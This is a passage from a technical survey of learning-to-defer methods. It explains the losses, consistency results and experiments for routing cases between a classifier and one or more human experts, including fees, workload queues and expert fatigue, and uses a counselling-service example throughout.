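Training can also fail when the loss is consistent but its minimum is hard to learn. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), found this problem when consulting the expert carries a fixed fee δ. In the form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss that they studied, the fee adds an extra term:

δ · Σ<sub>y</sub> (−log *p*<sub>y</sub>).

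The sum covers every label, including the wrong ones, so the term encourages the network to give each of them some output. This has the same effect as label smoothing, a technique that deliberately makes a classifier less certain. For cases the expert always gets wrong, the best outputs are:

*p*<sub>y</sub> = (η<sub>y</sub> + δ) / (1 + *K*δ).

Suppose the right label is certain and δ is 0.2. With ten labels, the right one should get an output of 0.40 and each wrong one about 0.07. With a hundred labels, these outputs fall to about 0.057 and 0.010. The right label still has the highest output, so the loss is consistent. But a network trained on limited data can easily confuse two labels whose outputs differ by less than 0.05.

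Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a small network that could consult a larger one. As the penalty for consulting the larger network rose, the small network became less accurate even on its own training images, a problem called underfitting. Mozannar and Sontag's original loss adds the extra term only on cases the expert gets wrong, so it underfits only there. The one-vs-all loss had a similar problem once Narasimhan's group extended it to include a penalty. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), Liu and colleagues later found a way to remove the extra term within a single round of training.

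The simplest remedy is to train the network to estimate the class probabilities and α without the fee, then subtract the fee from α when the system decides whether to defer. An operator can then change the fee without retraining. Narasimhan and colleagues also proved a limit on how much bad estimates can increase the system loss. With a fee of 0.2, if the errors in the class probabilities add up to 0.05 per case on average and the estimate of α is off by 0.03, the loss is at most 0.12 above the best possible.

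### Training only the rejector

Their other remedy freezes the classifier and trains a deferral score *s*(*x*) with this loss:

1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · φ(*s*) + (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + δ) · φ(−*s*).

Here φ is the same function as in the one-vs-all loss. The classifier's mistakes push the score *s* up, while the expert's mistakes and the fee push it down. The system defers when *s* is positive, and when the loss is minimized, this is the best deferral rule for that classifier. The fee no longer affects how the classifier learns.

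On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both remedies beat the joint losses for most deferral rates, especially when few cases went to the expert. When the penalty for deferring was high, the jointly trained systems did much worse than the small network alone. Adjusting the threshold worked slightly better than training a new rejector on these photographs, but worse on simulated data where a linear classifier couldn't estimate the class probabilities well.

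Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give losses that are both Bayes consistent and realizable consistent for training the rejector after the classifier, which they call two-stage training. These guarantees cover only the choice between the frozen classifier and the expert. On inputs where the classifier and the expert are both poor, no rejector can help.

The rejector may also have few useful examples. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that, with one expert and no penalty for deferring, the rejector's choice matters only when either the classifier or the expert is right, but not both. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about 180 cases in every thousand are useful. If the classifier has memorised the training cases, it gets all of them right, so none is an example of when to defer. The mixture loss had this problem on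 CIFAR-10.

### Too few expert answers

Basic joint training needs a reference label and an expert's answer for every case. For problems with two labels, Mozannar and Sontag proved a bound on how much worse the system with the fewest training errors can be than the best system in its set. The bound depends on how flexible the classifiers and rejectors are, meaning how well they could fit random labels, and more data reduces this part of it. But the rejectors' flexibility appears in the bound twice, and the second time the sample size is only half the number of cases the expert got wrong.

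With 10,000 training cases and an expert who is right 95% of the time, that second sample size is 250. It is even smaller for a more accurate expert, because she makes fewer mistakes, which makes it harder to learn where they occur. The bound is an upper limit, so the real loss may be much smaller. But a counselling service would face the same difficulty. If its safeguarding lead had judged 200 old conversations and got 80% right, the router would have only 40 mistakes to learn from about when not to send her a case.

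One response is to predict the missing human answers. Mozannar and Sontag did this on CIFAR-10H, where they had human answers for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images, and their system was right on 96.29% of test images. A simpler approach, training on the other 50,000 images first and then learning to defer from the 5,000 with human answers, reached 96.03%. The difference of about a quarter of a point is roughly the size of the variation between trials, and predicting the missing answers also sent about nine more images in every hundred to the human.

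Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, trained a model of the expert on a few of her answers and used it to generate artificial answers for the remaining cases. They tested this with simulated experts and real radiologists' readings. A few answers per class were enough for the combined system to outperform both the model alone and the human alone. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, used a few examples from each expert in a similar way. On three datasets, their system performed almost as well as one with complete information about the experts.

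However, artificial answers add no new observations of the expert. If the safeguarding lead has never judged a threat from a teenager, a model of her can only guess from the cases she did judge, and the deferral rule will rely on that guess. Charusaie and colleagues instead designed active-learning methods that choose which cases the expert should judge, so that training needs fewer of her answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) also tries to limit the cost of asking experts during training, a cost that most earlier work ignored.

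## How does a system choose among several humans?

Most organisations have several people who could take a case, and they are good at different things. Write *J* for the number of experts and α<sub>j</sub>(*x*) for the probability that expert *j* matches the reference label on cases that look like *x*. As Montreuil and colleagues prove, the Bayes-optimal rule still takes the option with the smallest chance of error:

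- answer if max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) ≥ max<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>(*x*);
- otherwise send *x* to the person with the largest α<sub>j</sub>(*x*).

If consulting expert *j* has a fee δ<sub>j</sub>, the system subtracts it from α<sub>j</sub> before comparing. The rule doesn't use overall accuracy, so the expert with the worst overall record should still get the cases she handles best.

Suppose the counselling service has these estimates for the client's message about his brother, where a fee of 1 counts as much as one error. The duty counsellor's fee is the highest because she would have to interrupt a session.

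| Who decides | Chance of matching the label | Fee | Chance minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Duty counsellor | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Safeguarding lead | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Privacy officer | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The message should go to the duty counsellor if there are no fees and to the safeguarding lead if there are. If every fee tripled, the three people would score 0.49, 0.65 and 0.59, and the assistant should answer. A service bound by the BACP framework would not allow the assistant to answer, so the lead would still get the message.

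Under the optimal rule, adding another person can never increase the system loss, because the system doesn't have to defer to her. In trained systems, adding a person sometimes does increase the loss.

### One softmax for all the answers and people

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, gave the first Bayes-consistent losses for several experts. One of them extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The network has *K* + *J* scores, one for each label and one for each person, and a single softmax covers them all. With *p*<sub>y</sub> as the output for the right label and *q*<sub>j</sub> as the output for expert *j*, the loss is:

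−log *p*<sub>y</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> 1{*m*<sub>j</sub> = *y*} · log *q*<sub>j</sub>.

Mao and colleagues derived a wider family of losses that includes this one. They assign deferral to expert *j* a cost *c*<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1 and replace the indicator with 1 − *c*<sub>j</sub>, so the loss can account for fees as well as errors.

If *A* is the sum of all the α<sub>j</sub>, the same calculation as with one expert gives best outputs of η<sub>y</sub>/(1 + *A*) for each label and α<sub>j</sub>/(1 + *A*) for each person. The best option still has the largest output. For the client's message, *A* is 2.3, and the outputs are about 0.21 for *disclose*, 0.09 for *withhold*, 0.26 for the counsellor, 0.24 for the lead and 0.20 for the privacy officer. The system picks the counsellor, which is correct when there are no fees.

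However, the counsellor's lead of 0.05 over her colleague has shrunk to 0.015, and each new person shrinks the gaps further. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a gap of 0.8. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the gap between the outputs for these labels is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. With eight such experts, it is 0.8/7.4, or 0.11, so adding people can cause the same underfitting as adding a fee.

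*When More Experts Hurt* demonstrates the effect on ImageNet with simulated dog specialists. Each was right 85% of the time on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new specialist covered different breeds, so the group got better as it grew, but the classifier and the whole system became less accurate.

The shared softmax also makes the estimate of each person's accuracy depend on the other people's outputs. At the minimum of the loss, α<sub>j</sub> equals *q*<sub>j</sub> divided by 1 minus the sum of all the experts' outputs. Suppose training sets the privacy officer's output 0.05 too high, at the expense of the labels. The estimate for the safeguarding lead then rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the counsellor's rises from 0.85 to an impossible 1.02, even though their own outputs haven't changed. Verma and colleagues proved that errors spread this way under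 the softmax loss but not under their one-vs-all loss, though they found trade-offs between the two in practice.

### When most of the experts are right

Montreuil and colleagues analysed what happens to individual training cases. If *t* experts are right about a case, the loss contains 1 + *t* logarithms. The derivative with respect to the score of option *i* is:

(1 + *t*) · (output for *i*) − (1 if *i* is the right label or an expert who was right, and 0 otherwise).

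If six of eight experts are right, the first factor is 7, so the case has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary classification. For a wrong label with an output of 0.05, the derivative for its score is 0.05 if no expert is right and 0.35 if six are, so training pushes the score down seven times as hard. But the cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where it hardly matters who decides.

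To isolate this fault, Montreuil and colleagues simulated 24 experts who differed only in how often they were right. On the cases worth deferring, the best expert was right 99% of the time and the weakest 75%, and whenever a weaker expert was right, all the better ones were too. The ideal system would therefore defer all these cases to the best expert. The system trained with the shared softmax got 64.6% of all cases right, compared with 99.3% for a system trained with their own loss.

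### How a system loses a rare specialist

*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a remedy called PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). For each training case, the loss rewards only the correct expert with the highest score at that point in training. The loss then has at most two logarithms, however many experts are right.

Montreuil and colleagues point out that training can lower an expert's score even when she is right. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are both right about a case, and their outputs are 0.30 and 0.25. The generalist gets the reward, so the derivative for her score is 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.4, and training raises it. The derivative for the specialist's score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so training lowers it, which widens the generalist's lead.

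One test of this used a rare kind of case that made up 15% of the data. On these cases, the specialist was right 75% of the time, and the generalist and the classifier were each right 60% of the time. Both experts were right on 55% of the rare cases, so the generalist was also right on nearly three-quarters of the cases the specialist got right. In five runs, the system trained with PiCCE never sent the specialist a rare case.

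This result doesn't contradict the proof in *When More Experts Hurt* that PiCCE is Bayes consistent. On the rare cases, the average loss has two minima. When the specialist's score is higher, she gets credit for the full 75% of cases that she gets right, the generalist gets credit only for the 5% that the generalist alone gets right, and the lowest average loss is about 2.10. When the generalist's score is higher, she gets credit for her full 60%, the specialist gets credit for only 20%, and the lowest average loss is about 2.36. The consistency theorem concerns the first minimum, which is the global one, but gradient descent that starts with the generalist's score higher can settle at the second.

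Overall accuracy can hide this failure. Sending every rare case to the generalist lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on those cases but by only about 2 points over the whole dataset. If the duty counsellor is the specialist for a few clients she has known for years, the service might never notice that the router has stopped sending her their messages.

The problem comes from rewarding a single winner. In the same test, the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax both sent the specialist about 99% of the rare cases. Specialists can also be hard to learn about for a simpler reason, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls expert imbalance. A few experts are the preferred choice for most cases, so few examples favor anyone else.

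### A separate output for each person

Montreuil and colleagues' own loss avoids both faults with the separate outputs described earlier: a softmax for the labels and an independent sigmoid (a yes-or-no probability) for each expert. With *u*<sub>j</sub> as the estimated probability that expert *j* is right, and *t*<sub>j</sub> equal to 1 if she was right and 0 otherwise, it is:

−log *p*<sub>y</sub> − (λ/*J*) · Σ<sub>j</sub> [*t*<sub>j</sub> log *u*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *t*<sub>j</sub>) log(1 − *u*<sub>j</sub>)].

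The constant λ sets how much weight the experts get in total. The derivative for expert *j*'s score is (λ/*J*)(*u*<sub>j</sub> − *t*<sub>j</sub>), which depends only on her own estimate and answer. If the generalist and the specialist are both right, training raises both scores. If six other experts are also right, the derivatives for those two scores and for the classifier stay the same.

They also proved a bound on the system loss *L* in terms of the surrogate loss *S*:

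*L* − *L*\* ≤ max{2√2, √(2*J*/λ)} · √(*S* − *S*\*).

If each expert's weight λ/*J* is at least ¼, the constant is 2√2, or about 2.8, for any number of experts. The constant for the shared softmax is √(2(*J* + 1)), which is also about 2.8 for three experts but rises to 7.1 for 24. For a counselling service with three people, the new bound's constant is therefore no smaller. Even for large groups the comparison is rough, because *S* is a different loss in each bound. With a fixed weight per expert, each new person also adds another source of error to *S*.

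In their main test on CIFAR-10, the best simulated expert was right 70% of the time, the next 69%, and so on, whatever the image showed. The table gives the percentage of images each system got right:

| Training loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
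| Shared softmax | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 |
| Classifier with no experts | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

All these experts were worse than the classifier on average, so the test mostly shows whether adding weaker experts harms the system. With most loss functions it did, because the system deferred far too many images or the classifier got worse. The system with separate outputs deferred only about 4% of images and gained about one percentage point. These figures may be slightly too high because they come from the same images the researchers used to choose the best version of each network.

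Theoretical guarantees didn't predict how the losses ranked in the CIFAR-10 test. In 2025, Mao and colleagues showed that the earlier softmax losses for several experts aren't realizable consistent, and extended their 1 − *t* loss to give one that is both realizable and Bayes consistent. In the test, the system trained with that loss deferred every image and was right on only 70.3%. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to the same weak training signal that can slow training with the one-expert version of the loss.

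On CIFAR-10H, with human annotators as the experts, the separate outputs had almost no advantage in accuracy. With five annotators, the new system was right on 96.0% of images and the best rival on 95.9%. With twenty, the figures were 96.1% and 95.6%, and results varied by about half a point between random selections of annotators. The difference in workload was clearer, as the new system classified about half the images itself and its rivals at most 40%. But Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) note in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* that each annotator labelled only 200 of the 10,000 images, and that Montreuil and colleagues filled in the missing answers with statistical predictions.

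In the third test, Covertype, the task is to predict which of seven types of forest covers a piece of land, with five trained models as the experts. The new system was right in 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone and 90.8% for the best rival deferral system. But its own classifier would have been right in 94.1% of cases if it had answered them all, so deferring made the system slightly less accurate. Montreuil and colleagues' loss protects the classifier well, but good routing also needs accurate estimates of who will be right.

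### Asking more than one person

The rule so far sends each case to one person. In top-*k* deferral, a recent extension listed in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system can select several experts for the same case. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes the first such methods, both for a fixed classifier and for joint training. The joint version, in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025), calculates a cost for every label and expert on each training case and learns to score them all together. Verma and colleagues instead choose which group of experts to consult using conformal inference, which sets a cut-off using separate labelled cases.

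Whether a second opinion helps depends on how the system combines the answers. If the three people at the counselling service make mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the duty counsellor alone. But subtracting all three fees, which total 0.19, would leave 0.68, which is worse than asking only the safeguarding lead (0.75). Two more people would also see the client's message.

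If the system asked only the counsellor and the lead, they would agree 71% of the time and be right in 96% of those cases. When they disagreed, someone would have to break the tie. Always siding with the counsellor would give the right answer 85% of the time overall, the same as asking the counsellor alone. If colleagues trained together and tend to miss the same things, even the majority vote may add nothing.

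### People who weren't in the training data

A network with one output per person has no output for someone who joins after training. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with meta-learning, training the system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. The system receives a small set of the new person's past decisions, called a context set, and a second network summarizes how that person decides. The deferral score depends on both the case and this summary.

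One version gives more weight to past decisions on similar cases. If the new case is a photograph of a car, the system relies mainly on how the person did on other cars, so it can defer to someone with a poor overall record who is good at cars. Without a context set, the classifier decides nearly 99% of cases. In a counselling service, a newly hired safeguarding lead would therefore get almost no messages until someone supplied examples of her judgement. Another version fine-tunes the network on each person's examples and can treat a newcomer who has none as an average expert.

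Bary and colleagues apply conformal prediction to an existing classifier, so they don't need to train a router. Conformal prediction replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of plausible labels. They use labelled cases to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the set for a new case has one label, the system gives that answer. If it has several, the system defers to the person who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart.

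Suppose a model narrows an X-ray down to pneumonia or heart failure. One radiologist is right on 90% of all X-rays but only 70% of the time when choosing between these two conditions. Another is right on 80% of all X-rays but 95% of the time on these two. The system sends the case to the second radiologist. If she leaves, the hospital can delete her record without retraining anything.

In tests on CIFAR-10H, the method reached 99.57% accuracy, compared with 92% to 94% for the models alone and 95% for the average annotator. It also cut the number of cases per person consulted by a factor of up to 11, compared with always choosing the most accurate person. These are best-case results, because Bary and colleagues report them at the error setting that gave the highest accuracy and measured each person's strengths using all of that person's answers except the one on the image in question.

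The method helps little when there are only two answers, because any set with more than one label contains both *disclose* and *withhold*. Each person's score is then just her overall accuracy, so every deferred message would go to the person with the best overall record, whether or not she knew the client.

### What to tell the expert

A person's chance of being right also depends on the information she has. When the system can obtain extra information for her, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, it has to choose the person and the information together. It finds the most worthwhile source for each person, or none if no source is worth using, and then compares people with those choices in place.

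Suppose pulling the client's file adds a fee of 0.03. The file raises the duty counsellor's chance of being right from 0.85 to 0.95, because she can connect the notes with what she remembers, but raises the safeguarding lead's only from 0.80 to 0.82. After all fees, the counsellor scores 0.80 with the file, while the lead scores 0.74 with it and 0.75 without it. The service should send the message and the file to the counsellor, although the lead was the better choice without the file.

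Training a system on the product of two separate losses, one for choosing an expert and one for deciding whether to get extra information, can make it choose the wrong expert. Suppose the expected total cost of using expert 1 is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, because the source is expensive, while expert 2's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the information. With exponential losses, the comparison becomes 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for expert 1 against 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore picks expert 2 because of expert 1's 0.90 option, which no sensible system would use.

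The paper's remedy uses one expert, whose unaided answer is available for every training case, as a reference. The system learns how often she is wrong, and how often each combination of expert and information is wrong when she is right and when she is wrong. If she is wrong 20% of the time, and a combination fails in 10% of the cases she gets right and 60% of those she gets wrong, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. This method makes good use of training data that lacks most of the extra information. The gains over using a single loss for all the combinations were small, with a total loss of 0.576 against 0.584 on a fact-checking task and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud detection. The experts in both tasks were models, so it is unclear how people would use the extra information.

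### Consulting someone without following the answer

In all these methods, the expert's answer is final once the system has chosen her. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, drop this condition for numerical forecasts. Their example is a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. If it is always 3 degrees too high and forecasts 20, the system should pay for the forecast and use 17.

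The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether the forecasts are worth buying. Early corrections are poor, so a useful forecaster can look bad, and if the system stops buying their forecasts, it never learns that they are useful. The proposed algorithm therefore gives a bonus to forecasters it is still unsure about. Under assumptions about how errors depend on the available information, its total extra cost over *T* rounds, compared with the best policy of this kind, grows no faster than √*T* · log(*T* + 1), so the average extra cost per round shrinks towards zero.

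On four data series, the algorithm had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. For weather in the German city of Jena, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the seven. As the fee rose to 50 times its original level, the share of rounds in which the system bought a forecast fell from 96% to 0.1%. All the forecasters were models or simulated sensors.

The same idea could apply to decisions with two possible answers. If someone is wrong 80% of the time, a system that does the opposite of what she recommends will be right 80% of the time. The standard rule would never send her a case. But a counselling service that disclosed a client's message because its counsellor had advised against it would struggle to defend that decision.

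The algorithm's guarantee also assumes that asking for an answer doesn't affect the outcome. That is reasonable for weather, since a forecast doesn't change the temperature. But a duty counsellor who reads the client's message might phone him, and the call could change whether his brother is in danger.

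## What if the humans are busy, tired or replaced?

The routing rules so far handle one case at a time and assume that the chosen person is free to take it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) listed this among several assumptions that rarely hold at work. The standard training method also needs a human answer for every training case, reference labels that don't depend on what the humans decided, and cases and people that don't change over time. The paper's running example is online shopping, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and fraud analysts check perhaps 5% of them.

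The analysts' answers are missing for the other 95%. Because the analysts get the purchases that are hardest for the model, a second model trained to fill in their answers may be wrong about the rest. The same gap appears whenever a company retrains a deferral system on its own records, since no human judged the cases that the system decided itself. Some methods for several experts need even more data. If all ten analysts in a team had to judge every case, the team would get through a tenth as many.

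The labels are a harder problem, because a shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. If the counselling service discloses the client's message and the police step in, nobody learns whether he would have hurt his brother. Leitão and colleagues describe two ways around this. One replaces labels with rewards, so that a declined purchase earns nothing and an accepted one brings either revenue or a loss, but a counselling service has no such amounts to use. The other fills in missing labels where the experts agree, which makes the labels depend on the experts again. Later work on capacity and changing experts mostly avoids the problem, either by treating the reviewer's answer as the truth or by testing on data where every case already has a label.

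### A threshold that ignores the queue

Suppose a reviewer is always right and handles six cases an hour. Deferring a case counts as 0.1 of an error, and each hour the case waits counts as another 0.06. When no cases are waiting, the system should defer any case on which its own chance of error is above 0.1. Normally, five cases an hour meet this condition, but one evening nine an hour meet it for four hours.

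| Hour | Cases sent | Cases reviewed | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 16 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The queue grows by three cases an hour for four busy hours, then shrinks by one an hour, so it takes another twelve hours to clear. The number of cases waiting at the end of each hour adds up to 96 hours of waiting, which counts as 5.8 errors. The system could have avoided all of this waiting by answering three more cases itself in each busy hour. If its chance of error on those twelve cases was 12%, answering them would have added 1.44 errors and saved fees worth 1.2 errors, for a net loss of only 0.24 errors.

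A stricter fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. If it sent the reviewer six of the nine cases in a busy hour, it would probably send only three or four of the five in a quiet hour, when the reviewer has time for all five.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, gives the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a pool of experts with a limited queue. If *h* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *b* is the number of cases waiting, the rule is:

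defer if 1 − *h* > δ + *W*(*b*).

As before, δ is the consultation fee. *W*(*b*) is the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more case to the queue, and it also depends on how much time is left. In the example, if twelve cases are waiting and no more will arrive, a new case waits two hours and *W* is 0.12, so the system should defer only when its own chance of error is above 0.22. If more cases will arrive, *W* is larger, because the new case may delay them too. Each of the twelve extra cases in the busy evening caused eight hours of waiting on average, mostly for other cases.

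To estimate *h*, the system samples several answers to each question and learns from completed reviews how often answers are right at each level of agreement. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts finished each review before the next question arrived, but when they were slower, the system had to account for it to keep costs close to the minimum.

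### Which posts deserve a reviewer?

Backlogs matter most where humans can review only a small fraction of cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. According to the paper, platforms typically estimate how harmful a post is and use two fixed thresholds. Software keeps posts below the lower one, removes posts above the upper one and sends the rest for review.

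In their model, each post has a type that the software can detect and an amount of harm that only a reviewer can determine. The harm is negative if the post is worth keeping. The software immediately makes a provisional decision and also decides whether to add the post to the queue. A reviewer who reaches the post in time can reverse the provisional decision.

Suppose every post of one type causes 0.1 units of harm per hour. These posts are close to the borderline, but removing them is always right, so a review would add nothing. Among posts of another type, three-quarters cause 1 unit of harm per hour and a quarter provide 1 unit of value per hour. Their average harm of 0.5 is further from the borderline, yet removing them all loses an average of 0.25 units of value per post per hour. If a post stays relevant for 24 hours, the expected loss from removing it without a review is 6 units.

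Lykouris and Weng's rule admits a post for review when this loss, multiplied by a constant, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a constant of 1, the second type of post is admitted only if fewer than six similar posts are waiting. Posts with less at stake stop being admitted at shorter queues. When a reviewer is free, she gets a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

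They compare each policy's average loss with that of a benchmark that also has limited reviewers. For policies that use only software or only humans, the gap can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. For their rule, the gap grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay relevant a hundred times longer, the bound rises only tenfold.

Both queue models assume that reviewers are always right, which removes the main difference between learning to defer and rejection learning. Lykouris and Weng also assume that a wrong decision does the same harm in every period and that a later review can reverse the decision. At the counselling service, only *withhold* could serve as a provisional answer, because nobody can take back a disclosure. The harm may also come all at once, so a review that finishes after the client's brother gets home from work could be too late.

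### Sharing out cases among a team

A single queue for all reviewers ignores the differences between them. Suppose two analysts can each take one more case. Anna has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A router that handles the cases in order gives case 1 to Anna, because she is better at it, and leaves case 2 to Ben. The expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, even though Anna no longer gets the case she is best at.

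Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that makes such swaps. It trains a classifier, then a second model that takes a case and an analyst's identity and predicts whether that analyst would be right. All the analysts share the second model, so training it needs only one past answer per case. For each batch of cases, a solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of being right, within each person's workload limit. An absent analyst's limit is set to zero for the day, so a change in the rota doesn't require retraining.

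They tested the system on a public dataset of synthetic bank-account applications, generated from real ones. A model flagged suspicious applications, and a team of nine simulated analysts and a classifier each had to decide about a tenth of them. The analysts' chances of error depended on the details of the application. In the main cost setting, missing one fraud was as bad as wrongly rejecting about 17 honest applicants. With the stricter of two alert settings, the average cost per hundred flagged applications was:

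| Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Best available person, one case at a time | 3.63 |
| Whole batch assigned together | 3.40 |

The new system did significantly better than the one-case-at-a-time method in five of six scenarios, and Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The model of the analysts was worse than chance there at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so it gave the solver little useful information. The older method also trained a separate model for each analyst, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how cases are assigned.

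Many of the same researchers had already published a larger test set, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), based on the same applications. It has 50 simulated analysts, including some who rely heavily on the model's score and some who are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. It also includes workload limits, absences and 300 test scenarios. The researchers simulated the analysts because they knew of only two suitable public datasets with real people's answers. One had 4,374 X-rays, and the other had 1,471 tweets, for which each person gave an average of 87 answers.

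Assigning a whole batch at once requires waiting for cases to accumulate. This suits a bank that can decide on applications at the end of the day better than a service that receives an urgent message late in the evening.

Learning to defer also changes which cases each person gets. If the best analyst receives the hardest cases, her measured accuracy may fall below that of colleagues who get easy ones, and a manager who looks only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that she is worse at the job. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and show whether anyone's performance has changed.

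### Experts who get tired

People do change, sometimes within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule can allow for this by letting the expert's chance of being right depend on time:

defer *x* at time *t* if α<sub>t</sub>(*x*) ≥ max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*).

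A change in the expert's accuracy matters only if it changes whether she or the model is more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time on some kind of case and the expert drops from 99% to 92%, she should still get the case, but if she drops to 85%, the model should answer.

Mou and colleagues' system isn't given α<sub>t</sub>, so it uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its past inputs. At each step, the network receives the new case and whether the expert's last observed answer was right, updates the summary and produces a deferral score. The training data include whether the expert was right at every step. In use, that information is available only for deferred cases, so after any other case the network reuses the last observed result. Mou and colleagues also tried a simpler design with a separate deferral output for each time step, which did about as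 well in most tests.

The first of three experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs in sequences of 50. The training experts were simulated, but their accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators from CIFAR-10H. For the final test, Mou and colleagues replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given. The table shows the percentage of images that each system got right:

| Annotator | Simulated, ignoring time | Simulated, with history | Real answers, ignoring time | Real answers, with history | Gain on real answers (95% interval) |
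|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454, sharp late decline | 90.4 | 93.7 | 87.7 | 91.5 | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004, brief lapse | 91.5 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54, milder late decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The third interval includes zero, so 200 answers are too few to tell whether the system helped with annotator 54. Mou and colleagues also chose three unusual annotators, from the only 18 of 2,571 who became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session. The accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that they replayed. The test therefore shows that the method handles real mistakes, which depend on the image as well as the time, but not that it can predict when somebody will tire in a new session.

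The second experiment used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and a simulated radiologist. The simulation took its pattern of fatigue over the working week from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, and its general level of accuracy from real radiologists. The measure was AUROC, roughly the chance that the system scores an X-ray with a given condition higher than one without it. Using history raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 when the fatigue pattern was based on trainees in general, and from 0.774 to 0.806 when it was based on the emergency department. But Mou and colleagues had amplified the fatigue, because at its original size it was too small to change who should read the X-ray. A hospital whose radiologists vary that little would gain almost nothing from using history.

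The third experiment used tweets in blocks of ten and entirely invented accuracy curves for the experts. Accuracy rose by 1.35 points with an expert whose own accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, 1.33 points with one who warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 points with one who improved with practice.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual timetable. On CIFAR-10, withholding all feedback about the expert lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the timetable, raising the system's accuracy by as much as 0.58 points when hers unexpectedly fell by 15. Relying on the timetable could also make the system worse. When Mou and colleagues ran annotator 54's sequence ten steps longer than in training and made the expert ten points less accurate, the system did 1.6 points worse than one that ignored time.

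In all these simulations, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases she gets. Real fatigue probably depends on workload, so each deferred case could make her next decision slightly less reliable. Mou and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Zhang, Nguyen and others that models a person's accuracy as a function of the work done so far. They also warn that an employer could use a running record of someone's mistakes to monitor her, and recommend using the record only for deferral.

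### When the system stops asking

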